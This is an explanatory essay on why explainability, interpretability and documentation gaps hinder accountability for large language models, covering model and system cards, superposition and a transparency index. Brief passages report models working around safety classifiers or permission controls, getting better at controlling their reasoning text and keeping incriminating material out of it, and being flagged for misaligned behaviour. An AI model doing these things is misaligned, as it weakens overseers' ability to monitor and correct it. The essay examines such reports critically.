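# Explainability, interpretability and documentation gaps in large language models as obstacles to accountability

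## What accountability requires and why language models make it difficult

A large language model is a system that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies and public bodies use such models to answer customers, write software, summarise records and sort applications for jobs or credit. When one of these uses harms somebody, the injured person, a regulator or a court may demand an account of what went wrong, and the organisations involved often cannot give a complete one. Sometimes they are withholding information or never recorded it, and sometimes nobody, including the company that trained the model, knows why it produced the text it did. Explainability research looks for the reasons behind particular outputs, interpretability research studies the computation inside the model, and documentation records how a developer built and tested it. How much each of these helps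 depends on what accountability requires.

### A relation between an actor and a forum

In political speech, "accountability" can mean little more than good conduct. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the government of the European Union, Bovens defined it more narrowly, in a way researchers can check against the facts. Under his definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an official, a company or an agency, and the forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional tribunal or, informally, a journalist.

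Under this definition, consequences must be possible, even if the forum imposes none. Otherwise, the actor is merely supplying information. The consequences need not be fines. Ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to punish but can still obtain redress. Publishing information is not enough for accountability. A developer that puts a long safety report on its website has informed the public, but no particular body has questioned the developer, which may have been free to choose what to include. Bovens therefore treats openness only as a precondition of accountability.

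Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, applied the scheme to computer systems by reviewing 242 articles from 2008 to 2018 and sorting their arguments by actor, forum, the relation between the two, the content of the account and the consequences. In the resulting definition, the account covers the stages of a system's life, and several actors (decision-makers, developers and users) may have to contribute to it.

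The system itself is not one of the actors. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since both play a causal part but intend nothing. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" because it shifts responsibility from developers, owners and operators onto the technology. Johnson, an ethicist at the University of Virginia, argues that public debate concentrates on algorithms and their opacity and neglects the actors, forums and shared norms that make accountability a social practice. The criticism is fair, but a court hearing a case against the right company still has to find out what the company did and whether it was at fault.

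### Four questions for an inquiry

Olsen's 2015 formulation of accountability, which appears in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, includes establishing facts, assigning causality and responsibility, applying standards to conduct and being able to sanction it. In Nissenbaum's account, which draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, actors are to blame only if they caused the harm and their action was faulty. Fault depends largely on knowledge. The law distinguishes people who intend a harm from those who disregard a known risk and those who should have noticed one. An inquiry must therefore establish what happened, why it happened, who knew or could have known, and who must answer for it.

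In a hypothetical case, a woman applies for a bookkeeping job and gets a rejection the same evening. The employer uses a screening service from a software firm, which sends each application to a language model that a third company trained. The model scores her application 41 out of 100, and the employer interviews nobody who scores below 60.

Establishing *what happened* requires records of the text sent to the model, which version of the model processed it, what it returned, and whether a person looked at the result before the refusal went out. *Why* concerns what lowered the score, which may have been a fourteen-month gap in her employment, her surname, or something that would not recur if the firm ran the application again. *Who knew or could have known* depends on which tests each of the three companies ran, whom they told about the results, and which tests a careful company would have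 run. *Who must answer* concerns which actor is accountable to which forum, for instance the employer to an employment tribunal or the model's developer to a regulator. A forum does not always need all four answers, since the law can sometimes assign liability when the cause is unknown.

### How a language model works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The computation depends on the model's weights (also called parameters), numbers that determine how strongly one part of the calculation affects another. *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) reports that large models have hundreds of billions of weights, or even more than a trillion, and are trained on a similar number of tokens.

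A training program, not a person, sets the model's weights. It runs the model over the text, compares each prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After enough repetitions, the model predicts well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. In conventional screening software, an investigator might find a line of code that subtracts ten points for a career gap. A language model could penalize career gaps in the same way without containing any such line.

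Developers then train the model further. They may fine-tune it on specialised text, or use people's preferences between answers as a reward signal, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Both methods change the weights again, and the second makes the model's behaviour depend on the people who rated the answers and the guidelines they followed.

The company offering the service usually places a system prompt before the user's text. This is a set of standing instructions, such as "score this application for reliability", which the person affected may never see. The prompt alters the output without changing the model's weights. The service may also add documents from a search or filter inputs and outputs, and a change to any of these components can change how the whole system behaves.

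Chance also affects the output, because the software commonly draws the next token at random according to the computed probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If "suitable" has a probability of 0.7 and "unsuitable" 0.3, about three runs in ten will produce "unsuitable", and the rest of the text will depend on that word. An investigator who resubmits the same application may therefore get a different score even though nothing has changed.

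A language model's behaviour can change even when its version name stays the same. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in gender, origin and university. In September 2025 and again in September 2026, the audit sent 5,400 requests with identical prompts to the same dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The overall pattern of bias across nine measured effects differed between the two years (p = 0.005), although no single effect passed the strictest test. The advantage for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and a repeat five weeks later gave 0.38. Facchini could not tell from the outputs whether OpenAI had changed how it ran the model or replaced the model behind the name.

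The three other models from the 2025 audit were no longer available for comparison. Their providers had retired two, and the service Facchini used to access the third no longer offered it. Notice periods for such changes ranged from zero to six months across the providers whose policies Facchini examined. Evidence about what happened can therefore be lost before a complaint reaches a court.

### Why the weights do not explain an output

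Suppose the developer hands over the weights. With the exact input and the record of random draws, an expert could then repeat the whole calculation. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token carries a list of numbers, and every layer adds to it. Leaving out some rescaling, the list after the last layer L is

h_L = h_0 + (A_1 + M_1) + (A_2 + M_2) + … + (A_L + M_L),

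where h_0 represents the token at the start, each A is the contribution of an attention module, which mainly moves information between positions in the text, and each M is that of a block which transforms the information at one position. None of this arithmetic is out of sight. The difficulty is that the numbers carry no labels, and nothing in the file shows which of them, if any, stands for a career gap.

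Examining a model's internal units, or neurons, one by one to see what each responds to often fails because many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several concepts with no evident connection. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a single unit that is active for the name of a city in one text and for a date, a piece of program code or a person's name in others. A tribunal could learn very little from high activity in such a unit while the model was processing the bookkeeper's application.

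The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each one a direction across many units. A toy model with two units and three concepts shows how this can work:

| Concept present in the application | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Career gap | 1 | 0 |
| Accounting certificate | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Foreign address | −0.5 | −0.87 |

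Unit 1 responds to all three concepts, so a reading of −0.5 could indicate either a certificate or a foreign address. When several concepts are present, their values add together. An application with all three features therefore gives (0, 0), the same reading as an application with none. The arrangement is useful only if such coincidences are rare and the model can tolerate some interference between concepts.

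Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis. Units can also become polysemantic in models with capacity to spare, and according to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. Some of the apparent overlap may simply come from words with several meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) presents evidence that most units active for both a financial bank and a river bank are responding to the shared word. These disputes matter little to an investigator, because under each explanation a unit's activity is weak evidence of which concept affected the output.

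### What disclosure can and cannot cure

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning, which need different remedies: deliberate secrecy, outsiders' lack of expertise, and the nature of the systems.

Disclosure removes secrecy because somebody holds the withheld information and could give it to the public or, in confidence, to a court. Liao and Vaughan list what developers often withhold, including the make-up and origin of the training data, the number of parameters and the resources spent on training. In the bookkeeper's case, one could add the system prompt, the model version and any test results.

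Disclosure does not fix a lack of expertise, since the bookkeeper could receive every file and still not understand them. But a forum can appoint an expert, who can read a system prompt or a table of test results without much trouble.

Some opacity comes from the nature of the system itself. Burrell argued that a procedure a machine has fitted to very high-dimensional data need not match the way people reason, and polysemantic units are an example of this mismatch. Liao and Vaughan wrote in 2023 that no technique gave a complete picture of the reasoning behind a model's output, and in November 2026 Barez and colleagues still describe a gap between what models do and what people understand of how they do it. Research may narrow this gap, but a disclosure order cannot, even one that requires developers to publish the weights.

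Training data can be hard to scrutinize both because it is secret and because there is so much of it. Even if a developer published all of it, a person reading five tokens a second without sleep would need more than six thousand years to read a trillion tokens. Search tools help only someone who already knows what to look for.

Secrecy mostly makes it hard to find out what happened and who knew, while the nature of the system mostly makes it hard to find out why. A forum needs to distinguish these two obstacles, because a company could otherwise answer a request for its test results by saying that nobody understands neural networks. Cooper and colleagues describe a comparable evasion. In their hypothetical example, tests indicate that a skin-cancer detector will be right 94% of the time, but its accuracy drops substantially in use. The developer can blame an unavoidable "bug", although the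 cause might equally be negligence or a change in the kind of cases the detector receives.

Disclosure also does not help when nobody kept a record. In 2025, Facchini's program did not store the model name returned with each answer, and a year later OpenAI's usage history no longer went back that far. The program code is the only remaining evidence that GPT-4.1 gave the answers that the year-on-year comparison depends on.

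### Many hands

Even with good records, it may be unclear who must answer for a result. When many people contribute to it, outsiders struggle to work out who did what and who is to blame. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, and in 1996 Nissenbaum named it one of four barriers to accountability in computing. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, find that machine learning has made it worse. Different groups may define the task, gather the data, train the model, choose between versions and monitor the result. A company that builds on somebody else's trained model inherits the work of all these groups and adds its own.

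For a language model, the chain runs at least from the developer, which trains and releases the model, through the deployer, which uses it in its own service or decisions, to the user, who enters the text. The bookkeeper's case has two companies in the middle, and she is not a user herself. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a business at the end of such a chain may be unaware of a risk. Suppliers may withhold what they know, probably for commercial reasons. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may arise only from the combination of parts, such as a harmless model and a badly worded system prompt. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for language model applications, adds that the person using the application may defer to a confident output and never really take responsibility for the decision.

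Bovens describes a way around the problem of many hands within an organisation by holding the whole organisation to account and leaving it to deal with its own staff. Courts and regulators often do this. It works less well for language models, because the people involved work for several organisations, and each organisation can blame the next. Facchini also points out that accountability rests on the assumption that whoever explains a system controls it, but a deployer has to answer for a model that its provider can change or retire at will.

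Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harms through the chain as a solvable technical challenge. That seems right for contracts, data sources and software versions, but it is harder to accept for training. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out that the contributions to a trained model are "folded into a single artifact". If the model marks down career gaps, the tendency may come from the original text, from the people who rated answers or from both, and the weights do not record which.

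### What the refused applicant could learn

Writers often use documentation, transparency, explanation and interpretability as if they were interchangeable. The bookkeeper would get something different from each.

The developer's documentation may include a model card, which describes the model's intended use, tests and limits, and the screening firm's should include its system prompts and a log of requests. She might learn from these records that the developer advised against using the model to rank job applicants, or that nobody had tested the service on people with career gaps, but she would not learn why she got 41 points.

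Transparency means giving outsiders information about the model and how it was made. It differs from documentation, since a firm can keep thorough records without sharing them, or openly admit that it kept none. If all three companies were transparent, the applicant would know that a model had scored her application, which version it was and what instructions it had received. Liao and Vaughan use the word more broadly, for whatever enables people to form an appropriate understanding of a system, so they count explanations as a form of transparency.

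An explanation is an account of why the model gave a particular output, for example that an applicant's score was low because of a fourteen-month gap in her employment. She could respond to that, perhaps by showing that she had been on parental leave. But the explanation may be false. The firm might have obtained it by asking the model, and a plausible sentence about the gap does not prove that the gap affected the score. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output.

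Interpretability research studies the model's internal computation in terms people can understand. A researcher with access to the weights might find a direction in the model's activations that appears to represent career gaps, suppress it, and rescore the application enough times to allow for chance. If the typical score rose from 41 to 63, that would support the firm's explanation. If it stayed at 41, either the gap had not affected the score or the model also represented the gap somewhere the researcher had not looked.

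## Reading a model card or system card

The bookkeeper may get no reply from the screening firm or the developer of its model, but she can read what the developer has already published. For a model that anyone can download, this is usually a model card. Large commercial developers publish longer system cards. Either document can show what the developer had tested and knew by the publication date, but the reader still has to check how well the evidence supports each statement.

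### What each document contains

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed the model card in 2019 as a short standard document to accompany a trained model. They illustrated it with two small classifiers, one that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. Their template asks for separate test results for different groups of people, since a good average can hide poor results for one group. Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, which adopted the card as a text file with a header that software can read.

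Timnit Gebru, who also worked on the model card, proposed datasheets for datasets with other colleagues in 2018, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. System cards came later and have no common template. They cover a model together with its filters, instructions and monitoring, because these also affect what users receive. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in March 2023.

| Document | Subject | Usual contents |
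|---|---|---|
| Model card | One trained model | Model details, intended and unsuitable uses, factors that affect performance, metrics, training and test data, results by group, ethical considerations, caveats |
| Datasheet | One dataset | Purpose and makers, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, suitable uses, distribution, maintenance |
| System card | A model with its safeguards | Summary of training, tests of dangerous capabilities, handling of harmful requests, resistance to attack, behaviour in realistic work, safeguards |

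In the bookkeeper's case, a datasheet might reveal that the training data included past hiring decisions.

### Checking a claim

To use a statement in a card as evidence, a reader needs to find out what test supports it, which version of the model was tested, under what conditions, who ran the test and whether an outsider could repeat it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages and gives many of these details.

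In one test, Anthropic measured how well the model could run an influence campaign on its own. The score fell in the range that the company associates with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. But Anthropic ran the test on simulated people, using a "helpful-only" variant without safeguards rather than either of the two models it released. The test also appeared saturated, with scores too close to the maximum to separate stronger models from weaker ones. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive. Quoting only the score would overstate the danger, but a reader who saw only the verdict could miss that the test did not rule the danger out.

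The version matters throughout this card because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards. Fable is for general use and blocks some tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users. Anthropic tested Mythos to measure underlying capability and Fable to measure what ordinary users get, and it states in each section which one it used. However, it describes Mythos as having looser versions of certain safeguards in the introduction, but as having none in the passage on evaluations. That difference could change the result of a test on harmful requests, so it would be worth asking Anthropic which safeguards were active.

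Test conditions can affect the results in a system card. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. When Anthropic tested it on claude.ai, its own chat service, safety instructions in the system prompt improved the results. A screening firm that writes its own system prompt cannot assume the better result applies to its product.

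Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, and outside evaluators contributed some. Findings from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, were consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research remains low. Figures for competitors' models generally come from the competitors or from public leaderboards, so a chart may compare Anthropic's own measurement with one that someone else obtained differently.

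An outsider with access to Fable 5.1 could rerun a public benchmark if given the same settings, but could not repeat Anthropic's check on internal use. The company reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or permission controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Verifying this would require Anthropic's logs and monitoring software, and the figure covers only the cases the monitoring caught. It also means little without the number of monitored completions, since 0.01% of ten million would be a thousand.

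The section on bias is the most relevant part of the card for the bookkeeper. It covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a set of multiple-choice questions that test whether a model relies on stereotypes. No heading in the table of contents concerns hiring. Even an excellent benchmark score would be weak evidence about how the model rates a job application with a career gap.

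Developers also correct cards after publication. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. It also corrected the effort level, a setting for how much work the model puts into a task, at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark. In April it had removed a quotation from its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a day after publication, because the words came from a different model. Anthropic recorded these errors in change logs, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a change log too. But several of the errors misidentified the model or setting behind a result, so anyone who relies on a card in a dispute should keep a dated copy.

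### Ordinary practice in 500 cards

Most models come with far less documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. These are open-weight models, which means anyone can download their weights. The researchers searched the model cards for safety-related words drawn from a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They also recorded each model's licence and any acceptable use policy, which lists the uses a developer forbids.

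Nearly every model (498, or 99.6%) had a card, but only 376 (75.2%) had safety-specific fields and 106 (21.2%) had an acceptable use policy. Words about information security appeared in 288 cards, words about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers in 256, and words about harmful bias in 183. A firm choosing one of these models to screen job applicants would probably find nothing about bias in more than 60% of the cards.

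A model's download count accounted for less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related words its card contained (R² < 0.01). The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google had many such words, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models had few.

Among the 500 models, the better-documented ones were not more popular, which is some evidence against the idea that the market rewards good documentation. *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that competition made cards standard because people choosing between similar models passed over those without reliable information. That may explain why almost every popular model has a card. Comparing popular models is a limited test of the argument, since the sample leaves out any model that failed to become popular because its card was poor.

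Counting words is also a crude way to measure depth, because a single matching word was enough to place a card in a category, whether the card described a thorough test of bias or only mentioned it. Chae and colleagues' criticism of the content is more informative. Safety passages often consist of a general warning, such as that the model "may generate harmful content". No test could refute that warning, because a model that has produced nothing harmful so far still might. It mainly helps the developer, who can later claim to have warned everyone. A useful statement would name the test, the failures and the conditions that made safety worse. For example, using invented figures, it might report that the model gave dangerous instructions in response to 4 of 200 direct requests, but 61 of 200 requests framed as role-play.

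Many cards also omit which older models were used to train the new one. A developer may train a new model on text that an older model wrote, teach it to imitate the older model's answers (distillation), or have an older model rate its answers in place of people. The new model can then adopt the older one's refusals and values without its users knowing where these came from. Chae and colleagues call this the "hidden heritage" problem. If the model that gave the bookkeeper 41 points had learned to penalize career gaps from another company's model, an investigator reading its card might have no reason to check for that influence. Large developers' cards can have this gap too. Anthropic lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, but does not name those models in its description of the data.

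Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that puts a model's origins ahead of its benchmark scores and includes its observed behaviour under realistic misuse. They also suggest machine-readable records that would stay with a model through each modification, because warnings can otherwise get lost when someone alters and re-releases it.

### Licences and use policies

A developer that forbids a use in its documentation may still be unable to prevent it. Of the 500 models, 61.4% had permissive open-source licences, most often Apache 2.0 (223 models) or MIT (63). Apache 2.0 gives users broad rights to use, change and redistribute the material without first accepting any terms. Chae and colleagues argue that such a licence conflicts with a separate policy against particular uses and often overrides it. They add that US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website merely links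 to. Developers of open-weight models also have few practical ways to find out what users are doing.

Other developers write the restrictions into the licence itself, as Meta does for its Llama models. Custom licences of this kind covered 17.8% of the sample. The cards for Google's Gemma models (3.4%) refer to a separate policy. The Qwen models (19.2%) mostly used Apache 2.0. Alibaba has a usage policy for them on its website, but Chae and colleagues didn't count it because neither the cards nor the licences mention it.

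Suppose the screening firm had built its service on an open-weight model whose developer had a policy prohibiting automated hiring decisions. Under a permissive licence, the developer might have no claim against the firm. The bookkeeper could still use the policy as evidence that a careful firm would have known of the risk. Her argument would be weaker if the policy appeared only on a web page that the model card did not mention.

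### What other reviews found missing

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, judged depth more directly by recording whether each of 100 Hugging Face cards detailed, merely mentioned or omitted each of eleven topics. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% bias and fairness, often superficially, while only about 20% mentioned interpretability. According to a chart caption, coverage of safety-critical topics is "often" below 50%, but among the percentages given in the text, only the one for interpretability is that low. The 65% is compatible with Chae and colleagues' 75.2% because the two teams used different samples and criteria, and both found safety documentation uneven.

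In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) drew up 43 requirements for what a model card should contain, based on 26 AI ethics guidelines, three documentation frameworks, three earlier studies of model cards and ten existing cards. The 2019 template covers 20 of the 43, so a card that followed it completely would still leave out more than half. Five cards praised in earlier studies covered 13 requirements between them, and five trending on Hugging Face covered 11.

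Most of the missing items are ones an injured person would need. None of the ten cards covered explainability or described a procedure for contesting harmful behaviour. Only one reported on an audit, and only one gave direct contact details for its developers. Ten cards are too few to estimate how common these omissions are across the platform, but half of the cards came from a list of good examples, so the omissions are probably not due to an unlucky choice of poor cards.

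### Why cards are hard to compare

Some of the difficulty comes from inconsistent section names. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different names, with usage information appearing under 97 of them and licences under eight. A program that looks for "Intended Use" will miss the same information under another heading, a problem that standard headings would fix.

Large developers' cards are harder to use because they are long and their results are difficult to compare. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards with supporting material, totalling about 476,000 words, or almost 32 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. They found that developers often run different tests, or run the same test with different tools, subsets of tasks or levels of reasoning effort. The leading models all score near the maximum on some older benchmarks,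 so small differences mean little, but replacing those benchmarks prevents comparison with earlier models.

Two system cards published in the same week use ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, to measure different things. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September, two days after Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic lists ExploitGym as a measure of hacking ability, whereas one of OpenAI's alignment tests uses ExploitGym problems to measure restraint, by checking whether the model declines to exploit a honeypot (a deliberately planted temptation).

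Both companies also reported that their new models might be harder to monitor. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI states that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought, and less likely to put incriminating information there. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its reasoning text, and treated this as weak evidence that monitoring might be harder. These statements do not show whether Astra or Mythos 5.1 is harder to monitor. OpenAI's overview also reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. The overview does not give the rate, so Astra's could still be high.

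Mamirov and colleagues tried to automate comparison. Their program searches for public documents about a model, and three language models vote on whether each topic is detailed, mentioned or absent. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. The program uses only what outsiders can find, whereas Stanford's transparency index scores whole companies, partly on information they supply. The program gave xAI, the maker of the Grok models, a score of about 80%, yet Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, released later, as the first Grok model with extensive card documentation. The two judgements may be compatible, because the program also drew on blog posts and technical reports. Its scores measure how completely a developer has written about a topic, so a high score does not show that the documented tests were good.

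### A card that users can act on

OpenAI (2026) published a model card on 16 November for a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse. Platforms already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, and classifiers help find new images. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), no developer of such a classifier had published a model card before. ROOST, which makes free safety tools, was a launch partner for the product.

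Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that OpenAI disclosed a serious racial disparity in the card. On the company's test set, the main signal detected about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. OpenAI also reported weaker performance on images of the youngest children and had not yet tested video.

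With this information, a platform could lower the score at which an image goes to a human reviewer, accepting more false alarms in return for fewer missed cases. It could also hire more reviewers, add a second detection tool, or keep its existing method for video. A platform that adopted the classifier after reading the card could hardly argue later that nobody had warned it about the disparity.

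Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) also gives OpenAI's estimate that, compared with its existing tool, the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones, and that flagged images would be about twice as likely to contain abuse. The second figure follows from the first, because finding the same number of cases among roughly half as many flags doubles the share that are correct. Early partners reported results in different units. At one company, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new abuse material; at another, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.

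Some of the praise for this card comes from interested parties. Mitchell, who proposed model cards, is one of Rodriguez's co-authors, and ROOST had long campaigned for such a document. Their argument is nevertheless sound. Competing developers publish no comparable figures, so nobody can tell how the gaps in their classifiers compare. If regulators and customers punish the one company that disclosed its weakness, the others will have another good reason to stay silent. ROOST describes an existing "tragedy of first movers", in which each developer prefers to let another publish first because such classifiers are hard to evaluate and the law restricts how anyone may handle the images.

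The classifier in the example is also easier to test than a general language model because it does only one job. OpenAI could test that job and report the errors by group, much as Mitchell and colleagues had intended in 2019. A general language model may score job applications in one company and write software in another, so its developer cannot test every use in advance.

### Limits that better writing would not remove

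Developers could close many of the gaps above by naming the version and settings for every test, replacing general warnings with results, disclosing which other models contributed to training, and saying whom to contact about a harm. These changes require no new research, although they take staff time and may reveal commercial secrets.

A card does not show what caused a single output, because it describes how a model behaved across many test cases, usually before the disputed event. Knowing that the classifier misses 38.7% of one group's images does not explain why it missed a particular one. Likewise, if a card reported lower average scores for applicants with career gaps, the bookkeeper would have grounds for suspicion, but her 41 points might still have come from something else in her application.

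A developer also cannot know how a model will behave in every deployer's setting. OpenAI's classifier card explains why precision, the share of flagged images that really are abusive, can differ greatly between a test set and real traffic. A classifier might detect 85% of abusive images and wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless ones. On a test set of 10,000 images, half of them abusive, it would flag 4,250 abusive images and 5 harmless ones, a precision of 99.9%. On a platform where one image in 10,000 is abusive, a million uploads would produce 85 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, a precision of roughly 8%. The classifier's error rates are the same in both places, but only the platform can find out how common abusive images are in its own traffic. With a language model, the deployer's system prompt, documents and filters also affect the results, so deployers have to test the combination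 themselves.

Readers also need outside sources to independently confirm what a card says. Chae and colleagues accept that developers have an incentive to report selectively, and they recommend outside audits as a supplement. A developer's summary of an outsider's work is still the developer's account. In the April 2026 card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic had to correct its description of findings from Eleos AI Research, an outside evaluator, to match the latest version of the group's report. A reader could check the correction only by obtaining the Eleos report.

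## Obtaining information that developers do not publish

When the model card does not help, the developer probably has some of the information the bookkeeper wants, such as unpublished test results or a fuller description of the training data. She might see it if the company chooses to release it or a law requires publication. Otherwise she depends on someone with legal powers, such as a regulator, who can demand documents that the public never sees.

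### What companies leave out

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and several other universities have measured how much developers disclose about foundation models, which are large models, such as language models, that people can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, the latest edition of the researchers' index, published in December 2025, scores 13 companies on 100 indicators.

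Each indicator is a question about the company or its main model, with a written standard for an adequate answer. A company gets one point for each standard it meets. Thirty-four indicators cover the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, including its tests, and 36 cover its use after release. One question is what the five largest sources of licensed training data are. Another is whether the company measured how much the training data overlapped with the test questions. Overlap matters because a model can do well on questions whose answers it has already seen.

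Wan and colleagues invited 23 companies to report on their practices, and seven did. The team compiled reports on six more, including Anthropic and xAI, from public material. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to their reports, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. A score therefore depends partly on how much effort the company put into the exercise.

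The companies' mean score on the index was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what happened to their models after release.

| Topic | Average share of points earned |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data (size, languages, outside access) | 15% |
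| Amount and kinds of use | 25% |
| Computing power, energy and emissions | 26% |
| Impact (which products and customers use the model) | 29% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Risks and risk tests | 32% |
| Capabilities and capability tests | 40% |
| Rules on acceptable use | 69% |

Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, but only two released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat them. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. An investigator trying to establish what one of the other nine knew on the day of release would find no such results. No company disclosed the overlap between its training data and its test questions.

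No company published detailed figures on how much people used its main model. Outsiders therefore cannot estimate how many job applicants a given model has scored, which would matter if it treated some of them unfairly.

Developers can release a model's weights without disclosing this information. Among the five companies with open-weight models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

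The index scores developers, so the bookkeeper would learn nothing about the screening firm's system prompt even if the developer got full marks. A company can earn certain points by stating that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that has it. Scores also depend on which topics are assessed. Mamirov and colleagues' program looked for different topics and rated xAI far higher than the index did.

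Even published information can be hard to find. For the six companies that had not reported on themselves, Wan and colleagues also had an AI agent search the same kinds of public sources. For each company, the agent found information that the researchers had overlooked on 8 to 17 indicators and missed information that they had found on 4 to 16. Experts had to discard results that only looked relevant. A claimant searching alone would probably miss a lot of relevant information.

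### How far transparency declined

The mean in 2024 was 58, but it is not directly comparable with the 2025 mean because the team wrote 55 new indicators for 2025, kept only nine unchanged, and made several of the others stricter. For example, the old index gave a point for any clear description of several capabilities, while the new one requires a list of the capabilities that the developer specifically trained for in the later stages of building the model.

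The set of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the index in 2025 and averaged 21.5 points. Without them, the mean would have been about 49.

Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. However, IBM and Writer raised their scores under the index's stricter rules.

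### Reasons for secrecy

Developers often say that disclosure would help their competitors. According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), xAI argues in a lawsuit over a California disclosure law that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals which data to collect. This is plausible because finding and cleaning data is expensive. IBM told the index team that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing.

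Yet IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model, and gave enough detail for outsiders to replicate its training data. A commercial company can evidently disclose that much, although IBM may have less to lose than a company competing to build the strongest model. The argument about competition also applies to only some of the unpublished information. A rival would learn little about how to build a model from the number of people who use it, or from the average score it gives job applicants with career gaps.

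Copyright suits give developers another reason to keep quiet about training data. Anthropic settled one, Bartz v. Anthropic, for $1.5 billion. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* argues that developers used to disclose more, but became secretive to gain a competitive advantage and avoid liability. Wan and colleagues see a similar reason not to publish the results of risk tests, since disclosing a known risk could help an injured customer sue.

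Fear of lawsuits explains why a company withholds its sources but is a poor justification, because a court would need that information to decide whether the company did wrong. The first-mover problem that ROOST described for image classifiers applies here, since a company that publishes its sources may attract claims that competitors avoid by withholding theirs. A law requiring all of them to publish would remove most of that disadvantage.

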